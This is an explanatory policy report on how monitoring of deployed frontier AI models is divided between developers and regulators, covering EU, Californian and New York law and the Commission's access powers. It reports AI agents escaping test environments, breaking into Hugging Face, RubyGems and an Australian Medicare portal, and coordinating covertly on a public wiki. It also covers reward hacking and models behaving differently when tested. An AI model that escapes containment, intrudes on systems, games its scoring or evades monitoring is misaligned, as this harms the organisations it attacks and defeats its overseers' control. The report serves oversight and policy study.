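# Dividing the monitoring of deployed AI models between developers and regulators

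## What is there to monitor once an AI model is in use, and who could do it?

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and assessing evidence about an AI model's use, behaviour and effects after its release. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use these models to write software, ask about their health, screen job applicants and run long computer tasks with little supervision. A fault can affect many users before anyone notices a pattern.

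The company that trains a model and makes it available is its developer (EU law says "provider"). Other parties also see some of what the model does in use. Cloud companies run it on their servers, other firms build it into their own products, and users see how it affects them. Outside evaluators test it, and public authorities enforce the law. In the European Union the main authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulations and international standards usually give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, supply or deploy a system.

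### Why testing before release falls short

Developers test their models before release, often at length. The tests usually use prompts that staff write, or hard ones they pick from past traffic. These tests can show that a model misbehaves under pressure, but they give little idea of how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

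Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of predicting whether a given kind of forbidden content would become more or less common after a release. The first used one of the company's standard test sets, made up of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The second was a simulation, in which the researchers took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Where the real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test set got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation got it right 92% of the time.

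Even the simulation once greatly underestimated a rate. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (a model earning a good score by a shortcut), at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and live settings, which better engineering might reduce. Without such improvements, only monitoring the released model would have revealed the true rate.

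Part of the trouble is that people always use a model through scaffolding, the software that gives it instructions, tools and access to files. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the scaffolding, while keeping the user's intent and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) the same. Behaviour changed qualitatively, and three frontier models reacted differently to the same changes. The experiment was small and covered only three of eight aspects of behaviour, so it establishes that the effect exists but provides little evidence of how common it is.

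Developers also change models after release, sometimes without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model now in use is the one that was evaluated. Customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek reach its model through the name "deepseek-chat", which covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. The same model can also behave differently between hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

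One person scored the developers using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author audited the evidence. The results therefore cover only what outsiders can verify, and developers may well keep better records internally. The missing link between an evaluation and a specific model version is technically feasible, though. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that the version hasn't changed.

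### Three streams of evidence

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the evidence about deployed AI models into three kinds, and a different party usually holds each.

**Integration and use.** This stream covers which products run on a model, in which industries and countries, and how much traffic they send it. The model's host, the company whose servers run it, usually has these figures. They could reveal, for example, that many operators of critical infrastructure have come to depend on the same model. They could also reveal gaps in the market to competitors, which is one reason companies keep them private. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that little of this information is public and that researchers often have to piece it together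 from surveys and voluntary reports, although Anthropic and OpenAI have released some high-level statistics.

The evidence of what happens inside applications consists of conversations, users' purposes, and the tools a model uses, such as a web browser. The application's maker usually holds this evidence. The host processes the same data, but its customers expect it not to look. Privacy is the main obstacle, and asking for consent biases the sample, since people who know that others may read their chats are not representative of all users. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists the duties that the EU's AI Act sets for businesses using "high-risk" systems: monitoring the system in use, keeping the logs under their control, and reporting certain incidents. These duties do not yet apply.

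**Impacts and incidents** include injuries, frauds and near misses, as well as slower effects such as changes in employment. Nobody routinely holds information about them, and much of it comes to light only because somebody outside the industry sees it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The operators of those services were already watching for faults. Harm that spreads thinly across many users may be even harder for a developer to detect.

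Users are an important source of information about deployed models. The EU has a complaint tool for AI systems within the AI Office's remit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Volunteers and researchers also run public databases of incidents, but these depend heavily on press coverage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for pooling reports from developers and users, partly to narrow the knowledge gap between government and industry. Companies hold some evidence of misuse, such as counts of refused requests and closed accounts. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report those counts may give them a reason to detect less misuse.

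Who holds information about a model's use also depends on how the model reaches its users. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, host and application maker, so it sees nearly everything users do in the application. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on OpenAI's GPT-4, puts a second company between the developer and the learner. The French developer Mistral made its Mistral Large model available through Microsoft's servers, which made Microsoft a separate host. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and there may be no company able to collect usage data at scale.

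Complaints, logs and usage figures are more useful in combination. A complaint that a chatbot gave dangerous advice is only an anecdote by itself, but logs can show what the model was responding to, and usage figures indicate how many other people may have had the same answer. To combine these sources, a regulator may need records from three companies and a statement from the person harmed.

### Five duties that can fall to different people

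Monitoring a deployed AI model involves at least five different jobs, and much of the disagreement about who should monitor AI is about who should do each one.

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chat assistant on its website. It runs on a frontier model that a cloud company hosts. A customer complains that the assistant told her she could safely combine two painkillers, and she became ill. The work might then divide like this:

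- **Building the access.** The cloud company writes the software that pulls out similar conversations and removes customers' names.
- **Vouching for accuracy.** The developer checks the records against its own and signs a statement that they are complete and come from the model version then in service.
- **Interpreting.** A university pharmacologist reads the conversations and judges whether the bad answer was a one-off or a habit.
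- **Acting on the findings.** The medicines regulator orders the assistant offline until someone fixes it.
- **Paying.** The pharmacy chain gets the bill.

Any of these five duties could be assigned to someone else. The developer could do them all, or the regulator could employ its own pharmacologist and recover the cost through a levy. One duty can also fail when the others are done well. If the export leaves out deleted chats, the pharmacologist may reach the wrong answer despite careful work. If her answer is right but she doesn't work for anyone with the power to intervene, the assistant stays online.

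How monitoring is paid for can affect the other four. Stein and colleagues, citing research on drug-safety studies, caution that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external assessments of AI in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope. Public funding avoids that conflict of interest, but taxpayers would then pay for the inspection of very rich companies.

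### The information gap

These duties are hard to divide mainly because the party best able to monitor a model also has a stake in the result. OpenAI's simulation study drew on about 1.3 million real conversations and on staff who could run an unreleased model. No regulator has ready access to those resources. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still useful predictions, so outsiders can do some of this work. But a bad finding can delay a developer's launch or bring a fine, and the developer decides what to look for and how much to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relays the argument that developers' incentives do not fit well with thorough risk assessment.

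That argument can be overstated, because developers lose customers when their products misbehave, and they need to know about faults to fix them. The 21-fold error in OpenAI's forecast is public because OpenAI's researchers published it. Outsiders cannot tell how typical such candour is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of developers' openness, added seven indicators on post-deployment monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure about the period after deployment was among the weakest areas in the index.

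Unlike a developer, a regulator can compel answers and compare companies, but it starts with little data and few specialists. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues wrote in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that governments had to rely on whatever information developers volunteered. But on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

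Legal powers alone have not given the European Commission the information it needs. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. That November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). These incidents happened during testing, but the AI Office faces the same problem with models on the market.

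Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, developers can lack information as well as regulators, and forcing a company to hand over its records helps only where it has recorded the right things. Stein and colleagues point out that a government also needs to know a fair amount before it can ask for the right information. That autumn, a group of civil-society organisations wrote to EU leaders to ask for more capacity to verify developers' claims. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations (letter summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

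### The range of arrangements

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to divide the work, several borrowed from other industries. Stein and colleagues suggest that regular reporting on AI use could follow the example of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. McKernon and colleagues describe the US nuclear regulator, which keeps a register of products that contain nuclear material and regularly inspects their manufacturers. *The Law of Stop* discusses a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators, who would have a right to publish, inside AI companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the AI Office has also asked experts for input on "embedded evaluations".

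The table runs roughly from the least outside involvement to the most.

| Arrangement | How it works | Example or model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring with reports | The developer watches its own model and sends the authority an incident report when the law requires one. | EU and Californian law |
| Model registry | The developer files standard facts about a model before release and reviews them twice a year. | Proposal by McKernon and colleagues |
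| Audit paid for by the developer | An outside firm checks the developer against stated criteria and writes an opinion. | Financial auditing |
| On-demand access | The regulator obtains documents, or access to the model, for one inquiry. | The AI Office's requests of August 2026 |
| Regular data feed | Companies send the authority aggregated usage figures on a schedule. | British payment data |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside assessor works inside the company with access close to an employee's. | Amodei's proposal |
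| Permanent supervision | The regulator's staff follow the company all year and can query models or records without a new request. | Bank supervision |

A government can combine rows. The EU already combines incident reports with access on demand, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external assessors under certain conditions. Moving from one row to another can also shift some of the five duties without shifting the others. With a data feed, the regulator takes over interpreting the numbers, while the companies still build the system and supply the data. An embedded evaluator may see far more than the regulator and still have no power to take a model out of service.

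## What must developers watch for and report themselves?

The European Union, California and New York all leave the everyday monitoring of frontier models to the companies that build them. Their laws require these developers to report certain events to a public authority. The authority therefore depends on the developer to decide what to look for and whether a finding is serious enough to report.

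### The duties in law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. They must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission has published a template for these reports, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

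The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a deadline in days and explains how to monitor a model, which Article 55 doesn't do. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories commit to keep gathering evidence after release about whether a model's risks are still acceptable, and to give independent evaluators free access to the model for this purpose. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults) and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.

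Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". The law doesn't require them to monitor ordinary use for smaller harms.

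New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues explain that its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version covered only harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the Act's reporting deadline as 72 hours, but its comparison dates from January 2026, before the final amendments.

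| Rule | What the developer must watch | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks and serious incidents | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Demand information, evaluate the model, require fixes, restrict or recall it |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Whether risks remain acceptable after release | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above | As above |
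| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Pass the report to the governor, legislature, federal government or state agencies; publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | A critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours (as of January 2026) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Publish annual reports; the state attorney general can seek penalties |

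The recipients have different powers. The AI Office can order a dangerous model off the EU market. California's Office of Emergency Services can share what it learns, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model, and only the state's attorney general can seek a fine.

The definitions of a reportable event also differ. In the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

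- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. It also refers to an "AI system", meaning a finished product, whereas Article 55 is about the underlying model.

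California's definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

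If a chatbot gives one user bad medical advice that puts him in hospital, the developer might have to report it in the EU, but probably not in California, because the harm is too small and nobody lost control of the model. If a model hides its activity from the developer's monitoring software and the developer catches it in time, California may require a report, while the EU's definition may not cover the event.

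Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. An authority that hears only about harm that has already happened is less likely to spot a dangerous pattern early.

### Models used internally or still under test

Developers often use their most capable models internally before selling them, and may never sell some versions. Kwon and Casper explain that internal use can carry different risks because staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. There are also no customers or outside researchers to notice when something goes wrong.

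Under SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But Kwon and Casper found that the law doesn't define "extensively", a word that helps determine which internal uses count. The state doesn't receive the underlying test data, and no independent body checks the summaries. Kwon and Casper also found similar gaps in New York's law, whose registration requirement identifies the developers but not the systems they run internally. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforceable only once a developer released a system externally.

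The EU's position is less clear. Under the AI Act, a company can put an AI system into service for its "own use", which suggests that the law covers at least some internal deployment. Kwon and Casper describe the main exception as narrow, covering systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. They also read the duty to report serious incidents as applying throughout a model's life. However, developers have to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Before then, the main document is a high-level safety framework.

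The incidents of summer 2026 made this a practical dispute, because most of the models involved were being tested. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first real test of the EU's AI rules.

The Commission says the Act can cover such cases. It told Soares (2026) that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, as *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* reports. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official similarly told Euronews the Act may apply when a model breaks out of its test environment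 and this affects the EU market.

The objection comes from the text of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this exemption means the law doesn't cover testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market or putting them into service, and that experts have no clear consensus on unreleased models. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say that the current rules don't cover the testing phase.

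Each side can find support in the law. The exclusion for testing doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the next sentence excludes models that a company uses before market release purely for research, development and prototyping.

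The Commission's reading has a practical advantage, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the model was for sale. But if the duty depends on effects in the EU market, a developer may not know it has to report until it has investigated the incident.

Formal proceedings could bring some clarity. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office might open the first AI Act cases that month, though the decision could slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

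### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that it had not yet released. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that, to find the limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk actions.

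The incident's start date comes from Hardwareluxx. The dates below for the events of 11 to 20 July come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage.

- **9 July:** During the evaluation, an agent exploits a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software and reaches the open internet.
- **11–13 July:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructs about 17,600 of their actions.
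- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- **23 July:** The Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it.
- **2 August:** The AI Office gains the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, even though OpenAI was running the test and had the records.

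Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol may matter. If that model was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to rely on an exclusion for testing before market release, at least for that model. The Commission would have a harder case if an incident involved only unreleased models.

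OpenAI seems to have reported promptly. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI notified the Commission within three days of its finding. But the deadline didn't start until OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so a developer with weak monitoring could take weeks to find out and still report on time. The Commission also had no power in July to fine a developer that failed to report, even though the duty to report had applied since August 2025.

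California's law probably didn't require a report of the incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. The clause on deception is the closest fit, because the agents got around OpenAI's isolation measures during a test of hacking rather than deception. The state would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

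### The Australian Medicare files

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The second case has a much longer delay.

- **18 June:** An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on a Medicare portal.
- **10 September:** Word of this reaches the Australian government, 84 days later.

Someone outside the government therefore knew before the government did. The agent opened the files about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the notice came about seven weeks after OpenAI told the Commission about that attack.

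None of the three laws clearly required a report of the intrusion into the Australian health portal. New York's was not yet in force. California's would have applied only if the incident had involved a death, an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception of the developer. The EU's definition covers breaches of fundamental rights protected by EU law, and the Commission's reading depends on effects in the EU's internal market. An intrusion into an Australian portal would normally involve neither such a breach nor such effects.

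Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisation that holds personal information to give notice of serious data breaches. If the files contained personal information, that duty would have fallen on the Australian side, which didn't know what had happened. The company whose agent opened the files would have had no such duty under the Act.

Even a strict deadline might not have shortened the delay. Reporting periods generally start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that took 80 days to discover this one could still have met California's 15-day limit. To prevent a delay like this, a law would also need to set standards for detection, such as a fixed number of days within which developers must check the logs of agents that can reach the internet. It would need to cover intrusions that cause no proven injury, too, and require developers to notify the victim as well as the regulator.

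### Why incident reports gave Brussels no overall view

In November 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen said that incident reports gave no overall view and that some cases had reached Brussels through the press. ECO reports that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a new round of questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved.

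These are basic questions for a regulator to be asking four months after the Hugging Face attack. The regulator can't answer them from separate reports on each serious incident, because it never sees the events that the developer considered minor or failed to notice. It therefore has no total to compare the reported incidents with.

In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, an online registry of software for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the site accepted no new sign-ups for four days from 12 May and that its operators deleted over 500 malicious files. Independent security researchers made the agents' role public in September. The researchers claimed that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI said that it couldn't confirm this, and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect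 public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The other case involved DseWiki, a German website for software developers that anyone can edit. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used it to store results and leave links and answers for one another. Four security experts counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026).

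Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported this. Infobae says that after the DseWiki story broke, the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report. Euractiv, writing nine days later, says OpenAI did not report the case. The Commission's spokesman did not say when the report arrived, so he may have been referring to the earlier notice about Hugging Face.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the one case it is known to have formally reported was also the worst. The company could defend that reading, because the Act doesn't say precisely how severe an event must be, and using a public website as a noticeboard doesn't obviously cause serious harm to property. But a regulator would have wanted to know about the episode in May, because it showed that large numbers of agents were communicating where OpenAI had not intended them to, two months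 before hundreds of them joined an attack.

### The case for leaving monitoring with developers

These failures don't show that a public authority would have done better. The case for developer-led monitoring rests largely on the need to respond within seconds or hours after a model misbehaves.

Developers can detect and stop misbehavior faster than regulators can. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated detection. Fast classifiers (small programs that sort text into categories) check what users send and what the model returns, and can block an answer before anyone sees it. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine the exchanges the fast ones flagged. Other software periodically reviews the logs for patterns that appear only across several conversations. The first layer has to run on the system that serves the model. The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office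 has about 125 staff, and they could not inspect all of that traffic live. The developer can also switch off a misbehaving agent immediately, whereas a regulator would first have to contact the company.

A log may show that an agent opened a file but not why. To find out, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, the tools it could use, its permissions and any recent changes to its safeguards. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, Hardwareluxx described the agents as looking for the solutions to their test. But METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The two explanations call for somewhat different fixes, and an investigator needs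 detailed internal records to choose between them.

Letting the developer search its own logs and send the authority only the relevant findings is safer for users' privacy than handing over the logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. The developer already processes those conversations, but copying them to a government would give the state a large store of private thoughts and create another target for thieves. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can sometimes work out whom a record describes.

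Commission officials accept much of this argument. In late July, one said the incidents showed how important it was for developers to put the necessary monitoring in place, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public.

Anthropic's response that month is probably the best evidence for developer-led monitoring. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems. The test environments were supposed to be offline, but someone had misconfigured them. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no password. An outside body would have struggled to do this review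 quickly, since it would have needed all the records and an understanding of how each test was supposed to work.

The case for having developers detect problems is much stronger than the case for letting them decide alone what to look for and what to report. Anthropic reviewed tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The company had the evidence for up to three months and looked for it only after another developer's agents had made the news.

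## Who builds the access when a regulator wants to look for itself?

A regulator that doubts a developer's reports can ask for the records behind them or run its own tests on the model. Testing requires accounts, software and computing power, which usually only the developer or the company hosting the model can supply. EU law lets the European Commission specify the access it wants and requires the developer to provide it. The American and British governments mostly rely on agreements with developers.

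### The EU procedure

Suppose several businesses complain that an AI coding agent sometimes turns off the security software on their computers. The AI Office wants to know how often this happens and whether the developer knew. The AI Act gives the Commission three powers it could use here.

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. In this case, it might ask for the agent's test results and a count of similar complaints. The request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The developer "shall supply" the information. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

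The AI Office can hold an optional structured dialogue with the developer before using any of the three powers. The developer's engineers might explain that a recent update caused the fault and show how they fixed it, which could make a formal evaluation unnecessary. But the AI Office would be relying on the developer's account. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that if these talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

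The AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information the AI Office has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. For the tests, the Commission can demand access through an API (an interface that lets software send questions to the model) or by other means, including the source code.

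Christoph describes the powers as a sequence of escalating steps, and they will probably work that way in most compliance cases. But the AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without first sending a request for information. If the panel warned of an urgent danger, the Office could go straight to testing.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can make a developer withdraw or recall a model, or restrict its sale. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, in this case perhaps by stopping the agent from changing security settings, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

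The Commission can therefore order a particular safety fix only if it has evaluated the model. Without an evaluation, it can still enforce the basic duties on documentation and copyright, impose fines or, judging by the article's wording, take the model off the market. The developer can also promise a fix during the dialogue, and the Commission can then make that promise legally binding.

### What the developer has to supply

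The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. Under Article 2, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of the access, including the deadline. The developer must then provide access that meets these specifications.

| What the Commission can require | What this prevents |
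|---|---|
| Particular technical means and components, by a deadline | The developer offers whatever is easiest, such as its public chat window, or takes months to offer anything better |
| Minimum performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (the number of answers in a given time) | The connection is too slow for a full test |
| The ability to inspect and change the system's state during use | Testers see the final answer but can't work out what led to it |
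| Model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Testers can study the model only from outside |
| Every level of access that employees have | The developer withholds tools that its own staff use every day |
| No technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation | Filters, account bans or contract terms block the tests |
| No logging of the Commission's activity, where necessary | The developer reads the test questions and prepares the model for them |

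Throughput matters because rare faults take a lot of testing to find. A tester would need some 100,000 conversations, for example, to see about 35 cases of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. That would take 69 days at one conversation a minute, but about 17 hours at 100 a minute.

Testers who can change the system's state can look for causes. They could stop the coding agent just before it turns off the security software, alter one instruction and see whether it still does so. With the weights, they could also study the model's internal calculations or retrain a copy to find out what it can do once it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

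Weights are also among a developer's most valuable assets, and a leak would be irreversible. The regulation offers some protection by requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission could answer its question through an API, it would struggle to justify asking for the weights. It could also examine the weights on the developer's servers, since Article 2 doesn't require a copy to be sent to the Commission.

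Employee-level access matters because it can cover the "helpful-only" versions that staff use and customers never see. A developer might argue that these are different models from the one under evaluation. But Article 2 lists "internal access" among the options and doesn't limit it to employees' permissions, so the Commission could ask for a tool or a combination of permissions that no single employee has.

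The clause on constraints deals with a common problem in safety testing. To check whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a tester has to send the kind of message that the developer's filters are designed to catch. An automatic system might block the answers or close the account, and the tester would then learn about the filter rather than the model.

If the developer could read the Commission's questions in its logs, it could train the model to answer them well without making it safer in general, and it would learn what the Commission suspected. But the logs might reveal that a thief was using the Commission's account, and they would provide a second record if the two sides disagreed about a result. The Commission can require the developer to disable logging only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Commission would then need to keep a reliable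 log of its own.

Having the developer build the access has practical advantages. Its engineers know the system and change it often, so a connection the regulator built itself might break with every update. The model's weights can also stay with the developer. The drawback is that the regulator then depends on the company it is investigating to provide the access.

A developer could supply a slightly different version of the model from the one its customers use. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders can't currently check this. Article 2 doesn't expressly require proof that the two versions match, but the Commission could require such proof in the conditions of its decision, or use access to the hosting infrastructure to check for itself. Article 2 doesn't mention payment, so the developer presumably pays to build the access.

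The Commission is trying to reduce its dependence on developers. It is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Even with its own test environments, the Commission would still need the developer to supply the model.

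### Outside experts and emergency orders

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation for it. When choosing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any evaluations they have already done for it. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert.

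That flexibility may be necessary, because few people are qualified to test frontier models and many of them have worked with developers. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR gets access to unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Banning such ties could exclude some of the people who know the models best, but being lenient about them could leave the testing to people who need the developer's goodwill for their next project.

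The Commission can hold an open call to create a standing list of experts, from which it can later appoint someone without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or appoint experts under the EU's general financial rules. A standing list would be particularly useful after an incident, when a new call might take longer than the tests.

The developer can object in writing to an expert's appointment but can't veto it. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This standard makes it harder for a company to delay an evaluation by objecting to every expert.

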